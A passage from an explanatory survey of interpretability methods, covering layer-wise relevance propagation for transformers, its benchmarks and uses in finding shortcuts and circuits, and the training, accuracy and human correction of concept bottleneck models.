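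Because the attention weights are held fixed, the explanation leaves out how the attention pattern was produced. In the example, changing the query from 1 to −1 would swap the two weights and lower the output from 3 to 1, yet the query receives no relevance. In a real transformer, the token that supplies the query also supplies a value and may receive relevance for that, but it receives none for directing attention to other tokens. Holding the divisor fixed has a similar effect. A large activation can shrink all the others by raising the standard deviation, and the map omits this influence.

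### Propagating through the softmax

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extend the explanation to the query and key. This requires a rule for products of two signals. They divide the relevance R of a product a · b equally:

R_a = R_b = R / 2

In the example, the attention weight of 0.75 and the value of 4 each receive 1.5 of the product's relevance of 3, despite their different sizes. The split is even because the product is zero if either factor is zero, so the 3 appears only when both are switched on. Averaging over the two orders in which they can be switched on therefore gives each factor half, as in the loan example.

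The relevance of the attention weights must then pass back through the softmax to the match scores. If xᵢ is a match score, sᵢ the weight that softmax gives it and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight, the rule is

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

The first match score receives relevance of 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5), or about 0.4. The second score is zero, so it receives none. The product rule then divides the 0.4 equally between the query and the first key. The table omits the second token, which receives no relevance under any of the three methods.

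| Method | First value | Query | First key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Ali and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

AttnLRP's softmax step loses about 1.1 units of relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss because softmax returns equal weights even when every match score is zero, so they regard part of its output as a built-in bias that doesn't come from any input. Ali and colleagues wanted strict conservation and would exclude such a bias. AttnLRP thus includes the query and key, but the total relevance on its map differs from the logit. For layer normalization, AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant, and Achtibat and colleagues show that this rule also follows from a Taylor expansion if the reference point is zero.

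### The 2024 benchmark

Achtibat and colleagues compared methods by replacing parts of the input with a baseline value, first from most to least relevant and then in the opposite order. If a method ranks the parts well, the model's output falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so they scored each method by the area between the two output curves. They tested the methods on ViT-B-16, which classifies images, and Llama 2-7b, a language model that classified movie reviews and predicted the next word of Wikipedia text.

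| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama 2-7b, IMDB | Llama 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Ali and colleagues, LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Ali and colleagues, LRP-γ | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

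Integrated gradients averages slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, and attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers. AttnLRP scored highest in every column. On the image model, however, the softmax step contributed little to its score. AttnLRP used LRP-γ in that model's linear layers, and giving Ali and colleagues' method the same rule raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06. Propagating through attention as well added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues saw no noise in the language model, so they used LRP-ε for both methods there, and AttnLRP still scored clearly higher.

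Achtibat and colleagues also checked whether the most relevant token lay within the correct answer to a reading-comprehension question. For Mixtral 8x7b, it did 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with the earlier method. For Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. The researchers present this as a test of plausibility, because a model may also use words outside the answer. They attribute the large gap for Mixtral to its softmax and gating operations outside attention.

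AttnLRP is still in use. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) applies it to models that combine text with images or sound.

### A different yardstick

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the two methods' relevance scores correlate with the effect of removing one token at a time. The tests used BERT, an older language model, on two sets of movie reviews. On SST, the correlation was 0.52 for Ali and colleagues' method and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

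When You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively, as in the 2024 benchmark, AttnLRP scored slightly higher than the other LRP method on SST (0.83 to 0.79) and lower on IMDB (6.36 to 6.75). Rankings based on single-token effects scored only 0.78 and 3.14, below both LRP methods. Single-token and cumulative removal evidently measure different things. If a review contains two words of praise, removing either one may have little effect on the model's prediction, while removing both changes it. The results therefore don't settle which LRP method is more faithful, but they show that AttnLRP's advantage on Llama 2 does not carry over to every model and test.

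You and colleagues located much of the disagreement in the softmax step. Bypassing it helped most in the middle and later layers, several of which spread attention fairly evenly. They suggest two reasons:

- Equal weights may be the softmax's default output rather than a response to anything in the input, but LRP still distributes relevance for them.
- When the match scores are large and similar, slopes at the current input may reveal little about what removing a token would do.

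Another problem with the product rule is that its results depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it computes 2 × 3 first, the rule assigns them relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12, respectively. If it computes 3 × 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. You et al. built two attention networks without softmax that computed the same function but multiplied in different orders, and found a correlation of only 0.79 between their AttnLRP maps. Standard attention can't be tested directly in this way because it has a softmax between its two multiplications.

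Two networks that take different intermediate steps can reasonably have different explanations of those steps, but a user who wants to know which input mattered has no reason to care about the order of multiplication.

Another gap is positional attribution, which *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls the "missing ingredient" in explaining transformers. Ali and colleagues computed relevance for token representations that already included each token's position, so a single score covers both the token and its position.

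### Rules for any architecture

New network designs have repeatedly required new LRP code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) note in *Always Keep Your Promises* that the software for AttnLRP needs a modified copy of each supported model. Their alternative, DynamicLRP, assigns rules to the elementary operations that make up every layer, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Its rules for 47 types of operation covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, including speech models and Mamba, which does not use attention.

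The main difficulty is that the software saves only the numbers it needs to compute gradients. The gradient of a sum with respect to each term is always 1, so the software does not save the terms, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues backward until it finds saved numbers from which it can reconstruct the missing terms. It then completes the postponed calculations.

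Coverage only means that a rule exists for an operation. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each term. When 3 and −1 sum to 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5, whereas LRP-0 gives them 3 and −1. As in the four-pixel classifier, dividing by size alone makes opposing evidence look like support. Transformers add each block's input to its output, so this choice could affect much of the network. Even so, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 on perturbation tests with the image classifier VGG, against 1.69 for a specialized LRP implementation, and performed equally well on a vision transformer.

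*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes several rules in a common mathematical form. It treats the backward pass as a two-player game that starts at the output. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or moves to a neuron in the layer below, and crossing a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. An input's score is the weight of the paths that reach it on one player's turn minus the weight of those that reach it on the other's.

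In ReLU networks, one version of the game yields exactly the gradient. Another, in which players choose randomly but favour routes with larger contributions, yields the LRP-αβ rules, most of which had no Deep Taylor derivation. For transformers, the paper fixes the attention weights as Ali and colleagues do and follows only the values, so its explanation of the output also takes the attention pattern as given. In a test of whether relevance fell on the right part of the image, this method scored 0.711, compared with 0.624 for the full gradient through attention.

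### Finding circuits with relevance

LRP also assigns relevance to every neuron, which makes it useful for finding circuits, the groups of components responsible for a particular behaviour. The standard method, activation patching, runs a model on one prompt, replaces a component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and measures how the output changes. This tests each component directly but requires a separate run for each one.

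Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but noise in the gradients makes its estimates noisy. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient, the component's relevance divided by its activation, and needs the same number of passes.

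They tested this method, relevance patching, on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. They used 100 pairs of prompts, with the two names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, which process each token separately, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. This was an extreme case, but relevance patching did better across the eight models tested. Because the comparison is with actual interventions, it is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a map that highlights the expected words.

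In a second experiment, the task was to find circuits in the small model Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects. Relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten integration steps.

Relevance patching improved less on the outputs of attention layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that choosing the rules more carefully could help. They use Ali and colleagues' rule for attention. Under this rule, a component that affects the output only by changing where later heads attend gets a score of zero, even if patching it would change the answer.

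## What relevance maps have uncovered in trained models

When a relevance map highlights something unexpected, it suggests a hypothesis about the model. Researchers can test the hypothesis by changing the highlighted part of the input, or the neurons that respond to it, and checking whether the prediction changes. Some findings made with LRP have passed such a test, but for others the map is still the only evidence.

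### A horse classifier that relied on a source tag

Machine learning researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for models that solve a task through unintended cues. The original Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, relied on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see a face.

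In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found such a model among classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses accurately, but for some photographs their LRP maps looked completely different. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright mark called a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing.

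Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector prediction from "car" to "horse". The edits confirmed both maps, including the network's, which showed no relevance on the tag. Test accuracy could not have revealed the problem, because the test photographs came from the same collection.

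### Sorting maps by strategy

The tag cannot explain how the classifier recognised the other four-fifths of the horses. Finding every strategy by eye would mean looking through thousands of maps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps automatically:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
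3. Group them with spectral clustering, which measures how similar the maps are to one another and summarises the result as a series of numbers called eigenvalues.
4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups, and give those groups to a person to inspect.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for horse images. One group highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs.

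SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and one group of maps highlighted it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this, so accurate maps do not guarantee that anyone will spot the problem.

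In the same study, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP maps to track how neural networks learned to play Atari games. For Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, they saved 200 versions of a network during each of six training runs and showed every version the same frames. They measured the relevance of each object relative to its area on the screen. Relevance rose first on the ball and then on the paddle. After about 50 rounds of training, it rose on the edges of the wall, where skilled players dig a tunnel to send the ball behind the bricks. The networks had begun digging such tunnels after about 40 rounds.

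In the pinball game, the maps showed almost no relevance on the flippers. Recordings showed that the network moved the ball by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid a penalty. In both games the maps fit the way the networks played, but this is weaker evidence than the edited photographs, because a network could, for instance, track the flippers without using them.

### Showing what the model used as well as where

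A map that highlights a source tag is easy to interpret because the tag is the only thing in that corner. Where several features overlap, researchers can use concept relevance propagation (CRP), the extension of LRP that Achtibat and colleagues applied to the Northern Flicker. It works in four steps:

1. Run LRP from the chosen class back to a hidden layer, which gives the relevance of every channel, or pattern detector, in that layer.
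2. Keep the relevance of one channel, or a few, and set the rest to zero.
3. Continue the backward pass to the pixels. The resulting map shows where the chosen channel found its evidence, and its total shows how much the channel contributed.
4. Find the images in a data set for which that channel received the most relevance, crop them to the relevant parts, and let a person decide what they have in common.

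The second step adds one factor to the basic propagation rule:

mᵢⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · δⱼ · Rⱼ

Here δⱼ is 1 if neuron j is among the chosen units and 0 otherwise. In the earlier two-input network, choosing h₁ gives x₁ and x₂ relevances of 4 and −2, and choosing h₂ gives −1 and 4. The two conditional maps add up to the ordinary LRP-0 map of 3 and 2, which does not show that each input supports the output through one neuron and opposes it through the other.

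The fourth step selects images by relevance because a channel can be active without affecting the prediction. Achtibat and colleagues examined several channels that would have seemed interchangeable from their activations alone, since all of them responded to buttons on both laptops and remote controls. For the class "remote control", the channels for round buttons received positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts received negative relevance, while for "laptop" the signs were almost the reverse.

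CRP also uncovered a Clever Hans strategy in a version of VGG-16. For a photograph of a safe, the ordinary map highlighted a horizontal band containing a watermark. The images that most strongly activated the channels behind this band suggested that the channels detected white strokes, but the images in which the channels were most relevant showed that the network mainly used them to detect written characters.

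Achtibat and colleagues then switched off the 20 most relevant of these channels one after another. They concluded that the watermark channels helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive. The test changed the network rather than the photograph, so it also removed whatever else those channels detected in the image.

One of the channels was also relevant to the classes "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", whose photographs contained similar watermarks, some barely visible. The same channel helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting the channel to remove the shortcut could harm legitimate predictions, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the affected classes.

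### Testing a model against biology

Anyone can see that a copyright mark in a photograph is not part of a horse, but researchers may not know which inputs a scientific model should use. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on gene expression, which is how active each gene is in a cell. One family, Cell2Sentence, gives a language model a list of the cell's genes, ordered from most to least active. Another, scGPT, represents each gene together with its activity level.

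The researchers froze these models and trained linear classifiers on their outputs to identify cell types, using about 61,000 blood cells and 61,000 brain cells. LRP divided each classifier's logit among the genes. Biologists identify cell types by known marker genes, and the genes LRP ranked highest matched these markers far better than the most active genes did. For the 22 blood cell subtypes, the match was also better when the prediction was correct.

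This supports the maps' biological plausibility more than their faithfulness, because an accurate classifier could rely on genes that are not on any marker list. Cell2Sentence may also rely on a shortcut. Relevance was highest for genes near the start of its input list, which are also the most active, so the maps cannot show whether the model used the genes' biology or only their position.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested faithfulness by altering genes, using the same kind of perturbation test as the 2024 AttnLRP benchmark. Higher scores are better.

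| Method | scGPT, blood | Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights constant | 4.948 | 1.198 | 1.085 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rules | 5.140 | 1.283 | 0.945 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.576 | 1.160 | 0.068 |
| Attention rollout | 0.885 | 0.017 | −0.002 |
| Gradient × input | 0.268 | −0.600 | −0.121 |
| Random order | −0.008 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

They used this test to choose LRP over the other methods and then to choose the LRP rules for each model, so the winning scores are not independent evidence that the maps are faithful. The best of several candidates on one test tends to do worse on a new one, and any flaw in the test will also have influenced the choice of rules. For Gemma2-2B and scGPT, this probably doesn't change the ranking, since even the weaker version of LRP beat every other method by a wide margin. For Pythia-410M, the weaker version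 beat integrated gradients by only 0.038, so the case for LRP is much less certain.

A second experiment provided a more independent check. The researchers simulated cells with 128 genes and a known regulatory network, then trained a model to predict how a cell's gene activity would change after an intervention on one gene. Removing the input that specified the intervention reduced the correlation between predicted and actual responses from 0.506 to 0.035. The sizes of the resulting output changes had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the relevance that LRP had assigned to that input. Replacing the AttnLRP rule with constant attention weights in part of the model barely changed the gene rankings.

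The maps were less useful for discovering regulation. In one test, the researchers assumed that a biologist knew only which of the six most strongly affected genes were direct targets of the intervention. The LRP rankings recovered these targets better than randomly chosen genes. But they did no better on the real network than on rewired ones in which every gene kept the same number of incoming and outgoing links. The maps identified genes that responded strongly, whether or not the altered gene regulated them directly.

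### A storm in a weather model

Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, applied LRP to a small version of Aurora, a transformer that forecasts the weather. They studied one event, the Great Storm of 1987. They propagated relevance from a middle layer's activations for the region covering Europe, rather than from the forecast, and set the relevance of every other region to zero. Their maps therefore show which inputs contributed to the model's internal description of Europe, parts of which may not have affected the forecast.

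Relevance for temperature, wind and sea-level pressure was highest around the head of the storm and its fronts. In a comparison case, it followed fixed geography, such as the mountains of Scandinavia. To test the storm map, Kasteleyn and Lucic masked the most relevant 1% of pixels in the North Atlantic region and measured how much the pressure forecast for Europe changed. The mean squared change was 3.31 times as large as when they masked random pixels, so the typical change was about 1.8 times as large.

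The highlighted pixels affected the forecast more than random ones, but random pixels are a weak baseline when a major storm is crossing the region. Masking the areas with the strongest winds would have shown whether LRP highlighted anything that an ordinary weather map would not.

Kasteleyn and Lucic also report that surface winds contributed to Aurora's description of the upper atmosphere, at a pressure of about 150 hPa. They take this as evidence that the model has learned the vertical structure of storms. The masking test did not examine this link, so the claim depends on the relevance map.

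### Changing relevance to reduce hallucinations

Allouche and Keshet used relevance to change the behaviour of models that answer questions about images or sounds. These models sometimes hallucinate, for example by describing an object that is not in the picture. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of these models, the image received only 10% of the relevance across 100 questions about objects that were present, and the text received the rest.

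Their method, LIME (unrelated to an older explanation method with the same name), makes temporary adjustments to the attention keys and values each time the model produces a token. A few steps of optimisation choose adjustments that reduce

−(1/|P|) · Σᵢ log sᵢ + λ · KL

where i runs over the set P of image or sound tokens, and sᵢ is token i's share of relevance after a softmax over all input tokens. The first term rewards moving relevance from the text to the image or sound. KL measures how far the adjustments change the model's probabilities for the next token, and λ sets the penalty for doing so. The model then discards the adjustments, and its weights never change.

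LIME raised LLaVA's average accuracy on questions about whether an object was in a photograph from 79.8% to 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best rival method. In another test, the share of captions mentioning an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, although the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were present. LIME also raised an audio model's accuracy on randomly selected questions about sounds from 56.2% to 63.4%.

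These gains could have come from the adjustments themselves rather than from where they moved the relevance. Allouche and Keshet therefore repeated the optimisation with different targets:

| Change in relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.24% |
| Higher for random tokens | 83.35% |
| Higher for all image tokens | 90.44% |
| Higher for the object in question | 92.12% |
| Lower for all image tokens | 82.65% |
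| Lower for the object in question | 79.82% |

The direction and target both mattered. But the correct answer to every question in this comparison was "yes", so an adjustment that just made the model say "yes" more often would also have raised accuracy. A bias toward "yes" can't explain the main results, because the questions there included absent objects and the captions contained fewer hallucinations.

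The experiment shows that AttnLRP's relevance scores are useful for steering these models, but not that each token's score is accurate. The increase in the image's share of relevance, from 10% to 17%, is also not evidence of faithfulness, because the method optimises that share directly.

### Which findings have been tested

The table separates findings that researchers tested by changing the input or the model from those supported only by relevance maps or by the maps' agreement with other observations.

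| Study | Tested by a change to the input or model | Not tested in this way |
|---|---|---|
| Lapuschkin and colleagues | Reliance on the source tag and on aeroplane padding | Use of hurdles to recognise horses; strategies in Atari games |
| Achtibat and colleagues | Contribution of the watermark channels to one "safe" prediction | Use of the watermark in other classes; use of button channels to tell laptops from remote controls |
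| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Dependence on the intervention input; effect of highly ranked genes on cell-type predictions, in the test that also chose the rules | Use of marker genes for their biology rather than their position |
| Kasteleyn and Lucic | Effect of the most relevant pixels on one storm forecast | Link between surface winds and the upper atmosphere |
| Allouche and Keshet | Effect of moving relevance towards the image on hallucinations | Accuracy of the scores for individual tokens |

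## How a concept bottleneck model decides and explains

A CBM computes its prediction from its concept scores, whereas a relevance map is produced after the prediction. According to Koh and colleagues, this benefits users, who can read the scores behind a decision and correct a wrong score to get a new decision.

The approach dates back at least to 2009, when Kumar and colleagues recognised faces, and Lampert and colleagues identified animals, by predicting named attributes first. Attributes shared between classes were especially useful for classes with few or no training images. Networks trained to predict labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate, so predicting readable attributes first seemed to reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested whether this was true of modern networks.

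### A bird with three concepts

A CBM has two parts. The concept predictor, g, turns an input x into a list of concept scores. The label predictor, f, turns those scores into the final prediction, f(g(x)).

Suppose a CBM has to choose between two bird species. For one photograph, its concept predictor gives scores of 0.9 for a red crown, 0.2 for a hooked beak and 0.8 for a wing bar, where 0 means absent and 1 means present. The label predictor computes a weighted sum for each species:

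- Species A: 2 × crown − 1 × beak + 1 × bar
- Species B: 0.5 × crown + 3 × beak + 1 × bar

| Concept | Score | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crown | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| Hooked beak | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Wing bar | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 2.4 | 1.85 |

The model therefore answers A. An expert who sees a hooked beak in the photograph can replace the 0.2 with 1 and let the model predict again. This is called an intervention. The total for A falls to 1.6 and the total for B rises to 4.25, so the answer changes from A, with a probability of 63%, to B, with a probability of 93%.

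The table also shows which concepts decided the original answer. A led by 0.55, the sum of 1.35 from the crown and −0.8 from the beak. The wing bar added the same amount to both species, so it did not affect the choice. With the other scores unchanged, the answer switches to B once the beak score passes 0.34. These figures are exact because the label predictor only adds up the contributions.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) write in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that linear label predictors are popular because they let people easily see which concepts matter. But a CBM's label predictor does not have to be linear. Koh and colleagues used a linear one for birds and a small three-layer network for knee x-rays, so a radiologist cannot read each concept's contribution to the knee prediction from a table of weights.

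### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a CBM by giving one of its layers exactly one neuron per concept and training those neurons to match concept labels. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that a task with m concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by m, so few suitable data sets exist. Once trained, the model needs no concept labels for new inputs.

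Training minimises a loss, which is a number that grows with the model's errors. The loss for a CBM has two terms:

loss = Σₙ [ L_Y(f(g(xₙ)), yₙ) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xₙ), cₙⱼ) ]

Here n runs over the training examples and j over the concepts, yₙ is the correct label, and cₙⱼ is the correct value of concept j. L_Y penalises wrong final predictions, L_C penalises wrong concept scores, and λ sets how much the concept scores count. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

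- **Joint training** minimises the whole sum at once, so the concept predictor can adjust its scores to improve the final prediction.
- **Sequential training** fits the concept predictor to the concept labels alone, and then trains the label predictor on the resulting scores.
- **Independent training** fits the concept predictor in the same way, but trains the label predictor on the true concept values.

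If λ is 0, joint training produces an ordinary network that isn't trained to represent the concepts. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

The choice between sequential and independent training matters because concept predictors make mistakes. Suppose the beak is partly hidden in many photographs, so hooked beaks score only 0.6 on average. Sequential training can produce a label predictor that treats 0.6 as strong evidence. Independent training uses only zeros and ones, so its label predictor will give 0.6 too little weight. But when an expert enters a 1, the independently trained predictor receives the kind of value it was trained on, whereas the sequentially trained one may not.

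### Accuracy on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested CBMs on two data sets. One, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), had 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients. The task was to predict arthritis severity on a four-level scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts were the properties in the radiologists' assessments that were common enough to learn.

The other data set, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers without expert knowledge marked 312 attributes, and they often disagreed about similar ones, such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote for each species and kept the 112 attributes that applied to at least ten species. If most crows were marked as having black wings, every crow in the training data is labeled that way, so a bird photographed from behind can be labeled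 "striped breast".

| Model | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird species | Error in knee concepts | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| CBM, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| CBM, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The knee errors are root mean square errors, which weight large mistakes more heavily. For the ordinary network, the concept columns show how well a linear classifier or regression could predict the concepts from its activations.

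Koh and colleagues describe the CBMs' accuracy as comparable to the ordinary network's. That is fair for knees, where the sequential and joint CBMs were slightly better. But for birds, the joint CBM made 14% more mistakes than the ordinary network, and the independent one 37% more. To separate the effect of the bottleneck from the benefit of the concept labels, the researchers also used the labels as an additional training signal for a network without a bottleneck. This lowered its error on birds to 16.2%. But correcting a concept in that network would not change its answer, because the answer does not depend on the predicted concepts.

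On knees, the sequential CBM needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a simplified case, in which concepts and labels are noisy linear functions of d inputs. With k concepts and plenty of training data, they compare how far an independent CBM and an ordinary linear model each fall short of the best possible accuracy. The ratio of the CBM's excess error to the ordinary model's is at most

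(k/d · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² is the noise in the final label and σ_C² the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 100 inputs and concepts a tenth as noisy as the label, the ratio is at most 0.18. If concepts and label are equally noisy, the limit rises to 0.55. A bottleneck therefore helps most when a few reliably labelled concepts determine a less reliable label.

Each bird concept was predicted accurately, but a 3.4% error rate across 112 concepts means almost four wrong concepts per photograph. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023), a single wrong concept on CUB raised the species error by 25%, so choosing the right concept to correct is valuable.

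CUB has become the standard test for CBMs. Skirzyński and colleagues counted 123 papers on these models since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB and only 6 used OAI. They criticise CUB because it has noisy, missing and subjective concept labels, and because correcting a bird's concepts serves no clear practical purpose. Much of the evidence about CBMs therefore comes from a task that few people would need help with in this form.

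### Correcting the concepts

To simulate an expert, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the values recorded in the data. In the knee task, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one that had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the recorded concepts came from a single radiologist, so the result suggests that one radiologist working with a CBM could do better than either alone. Koh and colleagues say that showing this would require studies with people.

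Independent training gave the best results once all ten concepts were corrected, as expected, since it trains the label predictor on true concept values. In the knee task, joint training with λ = 0.01 produced concept scores that matched the true concepts poorly, and replacing them with correct values slightly increased the error. For reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain, a linear label predictor also benefited less from corrections than the three-layer one, even though the two had been similarly accurate beforehand.

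Corrections on CUB are more complicated. The sequential and joint label predictors take logits rather than probabilities, and the logit for a probability of exactly 1 is infinite. Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data, or to the 5th percentile if the concept is absent. They also corrected related concepts together, since someone who sees a black wing can rule out red and white wings. This gave 28 groups of concepts, and they corrected a group only if the photograph showed the relevant part of the bird. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, partly because they chose the groups at random.

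Shin and colleagues looked for a better order in which to correct concepts. When they corrected individual concepts in random order, they needed 43 corrections to halve the error on CUB. They needed 12 when they started with the concepts whose scores were closest to 0.5, where the concept predictor was least certain. The advantage was smaller when they corrected concepts in groups, where they needed 7 of the 28 groups instead of 11.

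An expert who checks the most uncertain concepts first can still end up checking one that makes no difference to the prediction. In the three-concept example, the beak score of 0.2 and the wing-bar score of 0.8 are equally far from 0.5, but no correction to the wing bar can change the choice of species. Shin and colleagues also tested a rule that estimates how much each correction would change the final probabilities, averaging over both possible values of the concept, weighted by their predicted probabilities. In the example, the estimates are 0.19 for the beak, 0.02 for the crown and 0 for the wing bar, so the expert would check the beak first. This rule worked best on SkinCon, a data set of skin conditions, although its advantage over a random order was smaller than the gains on CUB.

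An intervention changes a score inside the model, not the actual knee or bird. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score could then make the predicted grade more accurate, but treating the swelling would not improve the arthritis. A CBM can show that a lower swelling score would have changed its prediction, but that is not evidence that treating the swelling would help the arthritis.

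### What happens when people use the scores

The simulated expert in these experiments always gives the recorded answer and never overlooks an error. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested 705 people instead. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were fraudulent and 342 told apart two species of sparrow. Each CBM had six concepts, and the researchers checked the sparrow images by hand because CUB's labels are species-level. Each participant saw ten items, eight of which the CBM classified correctly.

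| Help available | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |

People with access to the concepts did better than people without help, but not significantly better overall than people who saw only the model's answer. They also did not do much better than the model, which was right 80% of the time. The concepts were most useful on emails that the model misclassified. Participants who saw fixed concepts judged 68% of those emails correctly, while participants who saw only the answer judged 55% correctly.

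When participants could change concepts, they mostly changed those that were wrong. In the sparrow study, they altered 33% of wrong concepts and 5% of correct ones. But about a third of the participants in each study never changed any. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, a barely statistically significant advantage over showing the answer alone. Those who used the controls may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference in the email study. A more cautious reading is that corrections can help when the concepts are easy to see and people bother to make them.

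People can also use corrections only for cases that a model cannot decide. Skirzyński and colleagues propose a test in which a CBM checks completed Sudoku boards. Each of its 27 concepts represents whether a particular row, column or block contains every digit once. When the prediction is uncertain, a person checks selected rows or blocks rather than the whole board. The researchers measure the work saved as the share of boards the model decides minus the average share of concepts that people check. If the model decided 40% of boards and people checked 5% of the concepts on average, it would save 35% of the work.

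### Concept embedding models

A single number per concept leaves little room for other information that could improve the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced the number with a vector, or list of numbers. For each concept, a concept embedding model (CEM) computes one vector to represent its presence, c⁺, and another to represent its absence, c⁻. From the two vectors it estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and then mixes them:

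c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. Suppose a photograph has a hooked-beak probability of 0.2, a presence vector of (3, 1) and an absence vector of (0, −1). The mixture is (0.6, −0.6). If an expert sets the probability to 1, the mixture becomes (3, 1). To prepare the label predictor for such changes, the researchers replaced each probability with the concept's true value a quarter of the time during training.

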